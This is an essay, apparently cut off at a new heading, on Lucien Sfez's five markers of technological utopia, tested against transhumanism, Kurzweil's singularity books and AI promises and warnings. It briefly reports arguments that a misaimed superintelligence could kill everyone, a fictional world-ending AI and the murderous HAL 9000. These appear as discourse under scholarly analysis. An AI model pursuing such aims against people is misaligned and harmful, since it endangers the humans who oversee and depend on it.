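# Lucien Sfez's critique of technological utopias, applied to transhumanism and AI

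## What did Lucien Sfez argue about technological utopias?

Lucien Sfez (1937–2018) was a French jurist and political scientist who studied the stories that engineers, scientists, advertisers and politicians tell about technology. He argued that many of these stories are utopias in a strict sense, meaning accounts of a perfected world that technique (the French word covers both technology and its methods) will bring about, and that their form has changed little since Thomas More. He considered one of them, the dream of a perfectly healthy body on a perfectly healthy planet, to be a religion.

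Lucien Sfez came late to the subject of technological utopias. He began with administrative law and became known among political scientists for a book on how officials make decisions. In *Alain Gras, Pierre Musso, dirs, Politique, communication et technologies* (2007), a review of a volume in Sfez's honour, the communication scholar Bernard Miège dates Sfez's turn to communication to a stay in California in 1984. Sfez founded the journal *Quaderni* in 1987 and published *Critique de la communication* in 1988, *La Santé parfaite* ("Perfect Health") in 1995 and *Technique et idéologie* in 2002.

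Three related terms need defining because Sfez's essays of 1995, 2002 and 2005 don't use them. Transhumanism is the movement holding that humans can and should use technology to surpass their biological limits. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that no one can forecast how human affairs will change. A salvation narrative is a story in which God, or technology in the secular version, frees humanity from a fallen or doomed condition.

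### How one dominant ideology replaces another

In *From the World of Communication to the Utopia of the Body*, an essay from shortly before *La Santé parfaite* came out, Sfez starts from a pattern he thought he saw in history. An ideology motivates people as long as it remains a project. Once it has won, it is just the way things are, people hold it to its promises, and it loses its influence. Its parts survive, though, and reappear, rearranged, in the next dominant ideology.

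Sfez's example is the French republican motto. He thought that by the late twentieth century liberty, equality and fraternity no longer inspired anyone as a common project, though people still cared about all three. Promoters of communication technology offered a technical version of each. When that version also lost its appeal, biologists and ecologists offered another, which he called the Great Health, or perfect health: a purified human body on a purified planet, neither of which can be healthy without the other.

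| Republican value | Ideology of communication | Great Health |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Interactivity: the user can intervene in what the machine does | Genetic self-creation: people remake their own biological inheritance |
| Equality | Access to information for everybody | Purity: people know their genes and remove the bad ones |
| Fraternity | Conviviality among connected people | Communion with the planet, revered as Gaia |

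Equality changes most between the utopia of communication and that of the Great Health. For the enthusiasts of communication, transparency meant that everybody had access to the same information. In the Great Health, it becomes a duty to know one's own genes and reveal them to doctors and family. The German version of the essay, *Von der Welt der Kommunikation zur Utopie der Körper*, adds employers and insurers to that list. The addition matters because telling a doctor is part of care, but a family that tells an insurer can lose its cover. In *Une nouvelle idée du sacré*, Sfez (2005) published extracts from his American travel diary describing insurers who already refused to cover an unborn child with defective genes, or asked prohibitive prices.

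Sfez argued that communication lost its appeal as a utopia partly because it didn't deliver what it promised. Poor countries had little access to what it offered, and viewers were free only to change channels. He also found communication oppressive, and coined the word "tautism" to describe this. The word combines tautology (the media imitate and confirm one another), autism (individuals sit inside a web of information that they cannot leave) and totalitarian (one system collects and administers all information).

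Tautism sets in when people can no longer tell which of two models of communication they are dealing with. In the first, which Sierra's review of *Crítica de la comunicación* calls the logic of billiards, a sender transmits a message to a receiver, as one ball strikes another. In the second, communication resembles the life of an organism, whose parts express a whole they already belong to. A television viewer, for example, feels present at an event although somebody else has chosen and cut the pictures. *Lucien Sfez e a tecnologia vista como narrativa* (Nunes Larangeira, 2008) quotes Sfez as adding that viewers lend the machine their own faculties and then receive them back as if they came from a technological heaven. Miège complains that the success of the word has far outrun any precise knowledge of what it means.

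Sfez declared the ideology of communication finished too early. He was writing in the first years of the public web, and he took the "information super-highway" for the ideology's peak. Miège, who had resisted the argument since a conference in 1988, replied that information and communication were far from outdated. Little in Sfez's analysis of utopias depends on when the ideology ended, but the mistake is a reason for caution about his supposed law that one ideology succeeds another, because he gives no way of telling, at the time, whether an ideology is declining or becoming established.

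### The five markers

Utopias recommend very different things, but Sfez claimed that they share a narrative form, and he drew five markers of it from the classical texts.

1. The place is isolated. An island is best, behind dykes, ramparts or rough seas, and the inhabitants examine the traveller before they let him in. Lord Carisdall, the visitor in Étienne Cabet's *Icarie*, has to pass three months of tests in a town on the way.
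2. The narrator is all-powerful. A traveller comes home and reports what he saw, and the reader has no other witness. The philosopher Louis Marin once tried to draw a map from More's *Utopia* and failed, because the territories in the different chapters are incompatible. Readers do not notice.
3. Hygienic rules govern life. Cabet's Icarians ban tobacco on grounds of health and vote on their foods. In *Les Cinq Cents Millions de la Bégum*, Jules Verne gives the citizens of his model city the watchword "wash, wash". A clean body stands for a clean soul, so sexual offences come under the same heading, and in Burton's utopia adultery carries the death penalty.
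4. There is a technical imaginary, meaning that technique does at a stroke what would otherwise take centuries. The device need not be a machine. Charles Fourier relied on a mechanics of numbers, Cabet on laws for distributing wealth, Verne on tools.
5. The story returns to an origin. Here Sfez's example is not a book at all but the eighteenth-century missionaries, above all the Jesuits, who gave the Indians they met new names and a new language, destroyed their villages and rebuilt them on geometrical lines. The missionaries thought that they were restoring these people to their true, Christian beginning.

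In 1990 Sfez began looking for the ideology that would succeed communication, and after two years he settled on the life sciences. He visited two projects, the Human Genome Project and Biosphere II, and added a third, Artificial Life, during the inquiry. The Human Genome Project was an international programme to map and sequence human DNA. In its American laboratories he heard talk of humanity's Holy Grail, and of genes for violence, alcoholism and homelessness. The Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert promised to say who a person was from the genome alone. Sfez objected that this leaves out the environment, and with it history and culture. Biosphere II was a sealed glasshouse in the Arizona desert with five biomes, or types of habitat, and several thousand species. Four men and four women lived there from September 1991 to September 1993. According to Sfez, its aims were to find the conditions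 for purifying the Earth and to prepare a departure for Mars.

Biosphere II fits the markers closely. The dome is isolated in the desert like an island, behind glass that visitors can see through but not cross. Its inhabitants followed strict rules of life that they thought everyone should adopt. Their cholesterol fell, and Sfez remarks that by medical criteria they were healthier than anyone, though they went hungry for two years. Technique is essential here rather than an aid to the plot, because the project could not exist without its machinery. The enclosure also evokes an imagined time before the ailments of society, when nature and human artifice were still one.

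The Genome Project fits Sfez's features of utopia less easily. As evidence of isolation, he describes the laboratories as fortresses whose scientists guard their secrets against theft, and he cites the history of patents as proof. Yet he also describes the project as a tight international network and its scientists as a collective that publishes and debates, which fits poorly with isolation. He concedes that the hygienic rules are harder to identify among geneticists, and finds them in the goal of the work, a new race obedient to the "good" genome. The narrator is his closest match, because a lay public cannot contest what scientific committees report. The committees therefore control their story as completely as any novelist, and knowledge protects them more than literature protects the novelist.

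Sfez's most vivid evidence is the story of Emily, a psychologist in Berkeley, who told him that surgeons had removed her healthy ovaries as a precaution, on condition that she would not go on to have her breasts removed as well. Sfez saw this as a fantasy of purifying oneself organ by organ, and as a rehearsal for removing bad genes. But Emily's mother and aunt had both had trouble with their ovaries, which Nunes Larangeira specifies as tumours. Given that family history, the operation looks at least as much like an ordinary calculation of risk. Sfez mentions that in December 1995 a medical congress recommended such surgery for people with similar family histories. He takes this as a sign that the utopia was spreading, but the doctors could equally have had a medical reason for recommending it.

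A more general worry is that Sfez's markers may be too broad. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, he maintained that all three of his projects showed every marker, and then found the same markers in the ordinary hospital. In his account, the hospital is isolated by fear of contagion, ruled by hygiene and driven by machines, and its patients' bodies are as transparent to technique as Adam and Eve were to their creator. If an ordinary hospital qualifies, the list is useful for showing resemblances but much less useful for distinguishing a utopia from an institution with walls, rules and equipment.

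### More utopia than ideology

Sfez distinguished ideology, which justifies what exists and hides its inequalities, from utopia, which mobilises people and pushes them towards better days. He had read the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who at first contrasted the two and later stressed how they blend into each other. Sfez came to see them as opposite ends of a continuum.

The Great Health is part ideology and part utopia. The search for a gene for homelessness is ideological because it lets a self-satisfied society ignore every cause of homelessness except heredity. Biologists are also being ideological when they stretch information theory to cover all living things. But Sfez called the Great Health more utopia than ideology because he thought its force lay in its utopian form, the promise of a body and a planet without defect.

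Sfez illustrated the difference with Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. The gleaming white city above the workers' machines is a classical utopia, closed and pure, and its architect is the master of the story. Utopia gives way to the ideology of communication when a man from the city tries to mediate between the two worlds and the film ends on a handshake. Under that ideology, people stay where they were but are promised that they will understand one another. Sfez then imagined a sequel showing the new utopia, in which no one needs to mediate because biology has made everybody "white".

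Readers of classical utopias such as More's and Cabet's knew that nobody could build them. The American technological utopias of the late nineteenth century instead presented a perfected world as the near future. Many of their writers were engineers, industrialists or architects. Sfez counted 160 such books between 1883 and 1933 (though he gave Le Quotidien du Médecin a figure of about sixty), including Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, which had millions of readers. Following the historian Howard Segal, he saw little difference in vision between these novels and the real plans, communities and schemes of scientific management that developed alongside them.

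The central distinction in *La Santé parfaite* is between utopian stories and utopian projects. The Genome Project and Biosphere II complete the shift from the first to the second. A utopian project turns the markers into apparatus that people can try out, and combines its ideas about the future of humanity and the planet into a whole meant for everyone. Feasibility therefore no longer determines whether something is a utopia. Sfez insisted that both projects were feasible and well under way.

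He also called the Great Health "a true religion", meaning an actual religion (*wirkliche Religion* in the German text), not one whose doctrines are true. In the 1980s he had described communication as the religion of modern times, but in 2005 he wrote that this had been only a metaphor and that he had recently come to see his subject as "secular religions". He applied the word literally to the Great Health because of its themes, which include the search for the secret of life, the origin and end of the world, and communion with a sanctified nature. He does not define religion or ask whether anyone worships, so the claim is better read as a thesis about the content of the discourse than as a finding about believers.

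### Fiction that comes true

By 2002 Sfez had widened the argument from two projects to technique in general. In *La technique comme fiction*, Sfez (2002) argues that fiction drives technique, but warns that fiction does not mean illusion. He means a possible world that is coherent and habitable, close enough to daily life for people to believe in it and distant enough to leave room for their imagination. Novelists and inventors both make such worlds, but inventors intend to realise theirs. Both depend on what their public already finds credible. Historians of technique know of mills and ingenious machines that were possible in one country and unthinkable in another, or that someone invented but nobody adopted.

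Calling a technological promise a fiction therefore does not refute it, because some fictions get built. Biosphere II was built in the desert and people lived in it, but Sfez still found it full of fiction, which is why he called it a realised utopia.

Sfez criticised writers who forget that accounts of technology are stories told by someone, and he charged them with three mistakes that often occur together. *Chosisme*, or "thingism", presents a discourse about technique as if it came from the objects themselves, so that a narrative of progress passes for a plain description of what exists. Determinism assigns each technique its own type of civilisation, as Marshall McLuhan did with his tribal, scribal and electronic ages. Sfez thought such claims too general to refute. He also rejected the then recent suggestion that IBM's punched cards were to blame for the Nazi camps, asking whether the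 railway had therefore caused the death trains. Fetishism mistakes a part for the whole. People use "new technologies" to mean all technique, then the whole economy, and announce a "new economy" on the basis of what he considered clever tinkering that joined the computer to the telephone.

This approach is limited by its focus on discourse. Miège criticized it for this, arguing that Sfez deals only with ideas, whereas communication is also a technique for managing society, rooted in the material structures of production. Patents, insurers and research budgets appear in Sfez's essays only as marginal illustrations. He can explain why people found the Genome Project exciting, but he has much less to say about who paid for it and what they got.

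In a December 2007 interview with Nunes Larangeira, Sfez said that technology is not our enemy, citing medicines and transplants. He separated technique, the actual objects with their history, from technology, which he took literally as discourse about technique. He was equally dismissive of Paul Virilio, who thought technique carries humanity towards nothingness, and Nicholas Negroponte, who promised a glorious future. Taïeb and Candel, his successors at *Quaderni*, go further in *Fictions du pouvoir* (2020), reporting that he judged technophobia reactionary, though they do not quote him. FMSH's *Quaderni* (2017), the research foundation's web presentation of the journal, has the same mixed attitude. It calls communication the new religion but argues against dismissing it as mere ideology.

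### How far "salvation" is his word

The Christian pattern in all this is easy to recognise, but Sfez does not call it salvation. The French word, *salut*, occurs neither in *La technique comme fiction* nor in *Une nouvelle idée du sacré*, where he writes of utopia, fiction, the sacred and secular religion. He comes closest in the 1995 essay, in which the purpose of technique is to reach "a state of grace, a Paradise Regained". The German version also has the state of grace, but it has a rediscovered Garden of Eden in place of the allusion to Milton. Translation has also added some religious colour. In the English text a new race is "delivered from bad genes", while in the corresponding French sentence of 2005 it is simply rid of them (*débarrassée*).

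Calling Sfez's account a salvation narrative is an interpretation, though one with some justification. He describes an origin, an impurity and a technical restoration, and in 2007 he compared the promised human being to Adam before original sin. But he stresses purification and return much more than rescue. The closest thing to a rescue is the plan to leave for Mars before humans blow up the Earth.

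Taïeb and Candel contrast the ideologies Sfez studied, which had settled into administrative law and rational procedure, with the messianic kind that became a secular religion in the early twentieth century. Sfez was himself wary of the messianic reading. When his interviewer reminded him of his old line that interaction is the new Christ, he explained that interactivity had taken Christ's place as the link between heaven and earth. The interviewer asked whether it was then prophetic or messianic, and Sfez told him to clear his mind of the idea, which marketers had thought up fifteen years earlier to sell computers.

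## Does his analysis fit transhumanism and the singularity?

Sfez came closest to these subjects in his third case, Artificial Life, a field whose researchers write programs that they hope will count as living things, not just models of them. In October 1992 he interviewed Christopher Langton, who led such work at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. In his French account, Sfez describes digital creatures that mate, bear young, feed on electronic food, live in herds, fall ill and die. Langton called them our successors, said that people who can create their successors are gods, and offered to make the creatures immortal. Langton also worried about their legal position. He expected self-organising machines within ten years, and thought somebody had to decide whether people could kill them at will and how to punish one that committed a crime.

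Sfez placed this at the outer limit of the Great Health. Langton's creatures had no bodies to purify. Of everything Sfez studied, this most resembles the singularity, since human beings make a superior form of life that then takes over from them. (He called artificial intelligence "small" beside it.)

In 1995 Sfez wrote that the rules of utopian narrative govern all three of his cases, but he went through the five markers only for the Genome Project and Biosphere II. The French account of 2005 also goes through them only for these two, although its heading mentions three utopian projects. For Artificial Life, there is only a closing remark that the markers work "admirably" here as well.

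Part of the missing proof is easy to supply, because a world inside a computer is as closed as any island and its programmer makes all the rules. Hygiene is harder to show. Sfez thought the creatures pure because their makers had calculated their genes, yet they catch diseases and die unless the programmer decides otherwise. No humans live in this world either, so Langton was perfecting the creatures' lives rather than describing, as More and Cabet did, a life that readers might want for themselves.

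Sfez found a role for the human reader in "Souls in Silicon", a story with commentary that the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl and the roboticist Hans Moravec published in the magazine *Omni* in 1993. In the story, you are ninety in about 2050, still young for the time, and have six months to live. Surgeons connect your brain to a computer, which at first assists it. When the brain decays, your mind carries on in the machine. You now find people with bodies rather slow and prefer the company of other immortals. When your firm suggests retirement on your hundredth birthday, you have already taken a job with NASA, which wants minds without bodies for long flights.

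Transhumanists call this procedure mind uploading. Sfez thought the story summed up his whole subject, because it combined a mastered body, efficiency at work, space travel and immortality. Although he didn't name transhumanism in these essays, he had read and interpreted one of its typical stories.

### What French scholars made of it

Pierre Musso, who later co-edited the volume in Sfez's honour, applied part of Sfez's analysis to the internet in *Le cyberespace, figure de l'utopie technologique réticulaire* (Musso, 2000). He uses Sfez's distinction between utopian stories and utopian projects, and treats cyberspace as a project. He reconstructs its enthusiasts' reasoning as a syllogism: the brain works like a computer, because both are networks of simple elements; the internet connects computers all over the world; so it must be possible to connect brains and computers into one planetary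 intelligence. Musso objects that the first step is only an old analogy, since physicians had compared the brain to a net long before computers existed.

He calls the result a religion of immanence, one whose heaven lies in the earthly future. Whatever resists circulation disappears from it, including territory, the state and the body. The hero of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, where the term "cyberspace" comes from, thinks of his body as meat. Musso traces the cult of networks to the followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon. One of them, Michel Chevalier, wrote in 1832 that the railway was the most perfect symbol of universal association. Musso argues that in their new Christianity the network took Christ's role of joining spirit and matter, and that promoters of electricity, the telephone and the internet have each revived the idea.

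This supports Sfez's claim that technological promises can take a religious form, but it gives little support to the five markers, which Musso doesn't use. The cyberspace he describes consists of connections that multiply without limit. Joël de Rosnay, an enthusiast he quotes, likens it to a boundless ocean, which is nearly the opposite of More's island. Musso also argues that if networks change society by themselves, nobody needs to think about how to change it, so a technological utopia can relieve people of the need for a social one. By Sfez's definitions, that is closer to what an ideology does.

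Emmanuel Taïeb, one of Sfez's successors at *Quaderni*, applied the idea of perfect health directly to transhumanism. In the abstract of *Transhumanisme et santé parfaite*, Taïeb (2019) argues that transhumanist texts on medicine belong to the "perfect health" paradigm and, more broadly, to biopower, Michel Foucault's term for power over the life of bodies and populations. People use technique to govern themselves and to resist a bodily fate they find unacceptable. But Taïeb doesn't share Sfez's alarm. He finds in these texts a realistic, or at least reasonable, utopia that uses technology for care, and he contrasts this reading with what he describes as an exclusively critical reception in France.

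Taïeb's verdict is compatible with Sfez's theory, which never required a utopia to be impossible or bad. But the verdict shows how much of the hostility in *La Santé parfaite* came from Sfez's choice of examples and tone. A person fighting a hereditary disease looks like a fanatic of purity in one description and a sensible patient in the other, and we can't use the markers to decide which description is right.

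The religious vocabulary has since become common. The 2018 dossier *La religiosité technologique* in the journal *Études digitales* has an introduction by Musso and articles on taking oneself for God, transhumanist religiosity and a "techno-religion" of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The dossier is evidence of a French school of interpretation, but not of agreement on Sfez's list.

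### Trying the markers on Kurzweil

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has written the best-known books on the singularity. The most recent, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil 2024), came out six years after Sfez's death and later than all the studies above, so the comparison that follows is a new attempt to apply Sfez's markers, not one of his own results. According to Penguin's summary of the book, Kurzweil predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 connect directly with human brains and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

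A test needs some way of failing, which Sfez never specified. The table proposes one for each marker.

| Marker | A text fails if | *The Singularity Is Nearer* |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated place | its perfected world has no border and nobody examines newcomers | Fails, unless a date can serve as a border |
| All-powerful narrator | readers can check the story against other witnesses | Fits in part |
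| Hygienic rules | it prescribes no conduct that keeps bodies pure | Fits in aim, but machines replace the rules |
| Technical imaginary | the transformation does not depend on technique | Fits |
| Return to the origin | the perfected state has no precedent | Fails, unless "origin" becomes very loose |

Kurzweil does not describe an island. *At the cusp of a new epoch* (Blog of the APA, 2024) quotes a passage from his book in which the brain gains "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", and the cloud is a worldwide network. A defender of Sfez could reply that the border now lies in time. Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he explains that he uses the metaphor because we cannot comprehend so radical a shift with our present intelligence. But he adds that we will enhance our minds quickly enough to adapt. And unlike a utopian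 island, which keeps most people out, a threshold that the whole species crosses together isolates nobody.

The evidence that Kurzweil's book has an all-powerful narrator comes mostly from the people who sell and review it. Penguin presents Kurzweil as a "legendary oracle", the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age" in the book's front pages, and The New Republic titled its review *The Prophet*. But this praise is not part of how the book is narrated. Unlike More's readers, Kurzweil's can consult other forecasters and wait to see whether his predictions come true on the dates he gives. The book does end with a "Dialogue with Cassandra", in which Kurzweil writes both his own lines and the objector's, and this is closer to what Sfez meant.

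The book blogger Warwick reports that Kurzweil expects huge numbers of microscopic robots in the blood to repair the body's cells and extend the maximum lifespan beyond 120 years. This would purify the body without requiring anyone to give up tobacco or vote on vegetables. Sfez did not require such rules of the geneticists either. By that standard, Kurzweil's vision meets the hygiene criterion, but so does most preventive medicine.

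Technique plainly drives Kurzweil's story. This only weakly supports Sfez's analysis, because he counted even laws as technique, and almost any plan for changing the world would rely on technique in that broad sense.

The return to an origin is the hardest part of Sfez's analysis to apply here. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally "The Universe Wakes Up". That last epoch sounds a little like the imagined origin Sfez described behind his own cases, a whole in which matter and mind were still one. But Kurzweil places this unity only at the end. Nothing in his first epoch was awake, so there is no original unity to return to.

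The sociologist Cécilia Calheiros sees the Christian parallel in the last days rather than in the Garden of Eden. In *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, Calheiros (2019) compares Kurzweil's six epochs with the evolutionary scheme of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that human minds would converge on a divine "Omega point". Both schemes move through stages of growing complexity to a fusion of biology and technology, and then to a final event beyond it. Her case for direct influence is partly conjecture. Kurzweil cites the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who had drawn on Teilhard, and she thinks it unlikely that he never came across Teilhard's work. The schemes are alike whether or not Teilhard influenced him directly.

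On a strict reading, the book fully meets one marker and misses two. It fits Sfez's description of the American technological utopias much better, because a practising inventor presents a transformed world to a mass public as the near future.

### A utopia without a present

Sfez thought that technological utopias were turning into a new genre, which he called "utopian science fiction". One of its two features is a compression of time. An ordinary forecast starts from the present, but this genre connects a remote past directly to a remote future and leaves out the present, which people could dispute. His example is the dinosaur. Dinosaurs certainly existed, but nobody knows exactly how they lived, and virtual reality fills in what is missing. Nobody can check the story's account of the remote past or the remote future against evidence, and each makes the other more believable.

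The other feature is that images come before the text. Readers of More had to picture Utopia from his words, whereas a film or simulation shows the thing first, and people tend to think that what they see cannot deceive them. Sfez believed this creates a half-world between the real and the imaginary, and he gave the Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s, as an example.

The compression of time describes Kurzweil better than the five markers do. *The Six Epochs*, in the Kurzweil Library, sets out his "law of accelerating returns", which treats technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution. This long history makes a merger with machines in 2045 seem like the next step after DNA, brains and technology, although nothing about DNA makes the merger any more likely.

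Kurzweil does discuss the present, however. He told Big Think that humanity is in the advanced stage of the fourth epoch, and his 2024 book has chapters on jobs and on the next thirty years of health. He has also predicted since at least 2005 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. That prediction can be checked in three years, whereas the genre Sfez describes depends on futures too distant to check.

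Langton's promise also had a deadline. His ten years ran out in 2002, but when Sfez retold the interview in 2005, he didn't mention that the deadline had passed. Sfez was studying the form of such promises, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether they come true. But a missed deadline is some of the best evidence about a prophet, and Sfez didn't use it.

### What transhumanists say about themselves

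Transhumanists do talk about transcendence. Calheiros reports that they mean something fairly concrete: freeing human beings from biological constraints, greatly increasing their abilities and making them "amortal". An amortal person stays healthy through a radically extended life but can still die, for instance in an accident. Most of the transhumanists she studied expect humans to merge with machines while keeping a body. A smaller group hopes to upload the mind and then join all minds in one higher consciousness.

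She comes closest to the language of salvation when discussing this last hope, writing that transhumanists credit science with the power to save and that a general artificial intelligence is the saviour in their grand narrative. She also notices that they contradict themselves when they prize individual control above almost everything yet imagine dissolving into a larger whole.

Yet Calheiros thinks it too simple to call transhumanism a religion. Its followers don't agree that they belong to one, and she finds that they don't draw on the spiritual content of existing religions. That finding is hard to reconcile with transhumanism's debt to Teilhard, which she also describes. She prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's notion of religiosity, a trusting relation to something higher that can attach to art, a country or science as easily as to God. Religiosity is a more careful term than Sfez's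 "true religion" because it describes an attitude that researchers can look for in people.

Marc Roux, president of the French transhumanist association Technoprog, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that real transhumanism offers neither absolute immortality nor an end to limits, only a radical extension of healthy life. He added that the association cares about democracy, social justice and the risks to health and the environment. But the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier told the same newspaper that turning people into cyborgs is an attempt to be done with oneself. Roux's programme fits a utopia of perfection poorly, since it keeps limits and accepts death. It is much closer to the reasonable utopia of care that Taïeb describes.

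A president speaking to a doctors' newspaper has good reason to sound moderate, so his denial is better evidence of what the association wants to stand for than of what its members hope. Gabriel Dorthe's thesis *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019), based on long fieldwork inside the French association, partly supports this. Dorthe describes hesitant activists who work hard to pass for rational and respectable participants in public debate, and whose attempts to found political parties keep splitting the movement. He also found that they are an audience for promises that scientists and companies make elsewhere, and are rarely engineers who mistake their dreams for reality. The devices they own often frustrate them, and they value these devices mainly as clues to the future.

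That last habit is close to what Sfez meant by a vanishing present. The rest of the ethnography is evidence against his analysis, or at least against inferring what a movement is like from its texts. If Dorthe is right, the French association has no all-powerful narrator; its members struggle to be heard, and they discuss stories that others have told them.

Transhumanists have also kept the perfect body of Sfez's Great Health but largely left out the perfect planet he tied to it. During fieldwork, Dorthe found that they seldom address the ecological crisis, despite what Roux says about environmental risks, and that when they do, their statements tend to contradict the movement's central claims.

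## Can it read both AI promises and warnings of AI catastrophe?

Sfez dealt with artificial intelligence mostly in his books on communication. *La communication*, a short textbook from 1991 reissued after his death (Presses Universitaires de France, 2020), claims that every advanced technology rests on communication of some kind. Communication is promised between humans and nature through biotechnology, among people through television and advertising, and between man and his double through AI. Sfez thought communication had replaced God and History, which no longer held societies together.

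The textbook sorts AI research by Sfez's two models of communication, the billiard table and the organism. It places classical AI, whose programs handle symbols by explicit rules, under the billiard table, and connectionism, which builds networks of simple units, under the organism. Sierra's review of *Crítica de la comunicación* names two pioneers of classical AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. Today's language models descend from connectionism, so by Sfez's scheme they belong with the organism.

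His main argument about AI is that people think about computers and themselves in a circle. Pech Salvador, in *Del tautismo y la comunicación en la era Frankenstein*, a review of the same book, traces this argument to Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self* (1984), a study of American children and adults who had grown very close to their computers. People first credit the computer with a self, then explain themselves as machines that work like it but lack its perfection. Cognitive scientists complete the circle by modelling the brain on the computer and forgetting that humans designed the computer. Sfez called the result a "religious tautism", and he called a society in which the machine rules its maker the "Frankenstein society".

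The circle is a good reason to distrust the model, but it can't prove the model wrong. Physiologists were right to compare the heart to a pump, which was also a human invention.

Sfez's idea of the Frankenstein society is also a warning about AI, although the takeover he had in mind happens in people's ideas about themselves. In the Presses Universitaires de France textbook, he rejects the view that computers only carry out a human program. He writes that they do not "think" but do take unpredictable paths. Writers on AI risk start from much the same observation and find it frightening, whereas Sfez hoped the surprises would stimulate human thought.

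### What the fear of breakdown measures

Sfez ends his 2002 essay on technique as fiction by turning from the appeal of Jules Verne to "apocalypse stories" in which all the world's computers stop. He recalls how firmly people believed that computers would fail worldwide on 1 January 2000, and concludes that this fictitious breakdown shows how much we love technique. On this view, people dread losing their machines because they can't imagine living without them, so the promise and the warning express the same desire.

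Stories in which the machines stop can plausibly be read as showing attachment to technology, because fear of losing something shows attachment to it. In the AI warnings of the 2020s, the machines keep running and the danger is that they work too well. Fear of a thing itself, such as the plague, need not show any attachment to it.

Sfez's remark does fit people who answer the danger with more technology. In *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kyrou (2018) reports that Elon Musk told a conference in 2016 that machines would leave us like house pets. Musk's remedy was a "neural lace", an implant connecting the brain to a digital layer of intelligence, and his company Neuralink set out to make one. Kyrou also quotes the French government's 2018 Villani report, according to which fiction has accompanied AI research from the start and sometimes guides its long-term aims. For instance,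 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky helped Stanley Kubrick imagine HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Other scholars have noticed that the promises and warnings are related. Ambrosio (2025), in *Techno-Utopias and Techno-Phobias*, treats hopes and fears as parts of one tradition of myth-making. In this account, political utopias since the sixteenth century have presented technocratic power sometimes as emancipation and sometimes as control.

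The same person can also write both promises and warnings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024 and later a companion piece on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, found the two consistent. Amodei sees the warning as part of the promise. He explains in the hopeful essay that he concentrates on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a fundamentally good future.

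### A promise and a warning under the same markers

Sfez died before either text compared here came out, so this is a new test of his five markers. The hopeful text is Amodei's essay. The warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than designing them, and so can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. They also argue that a superintelligent system with slightly wrong aims would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They demand an international halt.

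| Marker | Amodei | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated place | In part: a coalition sets terms of entry | No perfected place at all |
| All-powerful narrator | Weak: he gives reasons and a rough timetable | In part: one section is an invented story |
| Hygienic rules | The aim, without the rules | No: the rules apply to computer chips |
| Technical imaginary | Yes | Yes, but it destroys |
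| Return to the origin | Only in the title | No |

Amodei's essay fits Sfez's Great Health better than it fits the markers. Amodei expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten. The advances he lists include the end of most cancer, embryo screening against most genetic disease, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of about 150 years. He also hopes for "biological freedom", people's control over their own weight, appearance and reproduction. In 1995 Sfez had written that liberty in the Great Health would take almost the same form, which he called genetic self-creation.

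Amodei's plan has a border, which is surprising because he wants everyone to have these benefits. He proposes that a coalition of democracies first secure a lead in AI, then share the benefits with countries that support its strategy, until its adversaries are better off accepting the same bargain. The islanders in More's *Utopia* also decided whom to let in, but they didn't hope to admit the whole world, so the match is only partial.

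The fifth marker, the return to an origin, appears almost word for word in the Richard Brautigan poem from which Amodei took his title. In the poem, machines free people from work and people are "joined back to nature" among the other mammals. The poem also has the grace that Sfez spoke of. The essay itself describes no return. Amodei thinks AI would take humanity faster to where it was already heading, towards democracy and the rule of law.

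Amodei objects to religious readings in advance. He dislikes AI leaders talking like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he calls it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. He also lists things that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not hurry, such as the growth of cells. Yet he ends by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expects many people to weep when it comes true. This language suits Sfez's critique, although people can weep at the end of malaria without being religious.

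Yudkowsky and Soares are a harder case for Sfez. Their book includes a story in which a fictional AI called Sable causes the end of the world, but it has no paradise, lost or regained. They want to keep roughly the present world, with its diseases and its politics. The book does not meet the fifth marker.

Whether the warning of AI catastrophe offers salvation depends on what salvation means. If it only means that humanity escapes doom, then a treaty that prevents the doom saves us. But this reverses the secular salvation narrative, because politics saves people from technique. The nearest figure in Christian thought is probably the restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, who holds back the end without bringing in the kingdom. Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested using the time gained by a halt in AI development to make humans more intelligent. This is a hope of improving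 bodies through technology, and it is the only part of their position to which Sfez's idea of the Great Health applies.

### *Marbot* and *AI 2027*

Sfez took another tool for reading texts like these from critics' mistaken response to a fictional biography. The German writer Wolfgang Hildesheimer, who had published a much-admired biography of Mozart in 1977, published *Marbot* in 1981. It told the life of an invented English writer on art who had supposedly met Goethe, Byron and Schopenhauer and died in 1830, and it reproduced a pencil portrait by Delacroix. Some German critics believed Marbot was real and congratulated Hildesheimer on rescuing a fascinating figure from oblivion.

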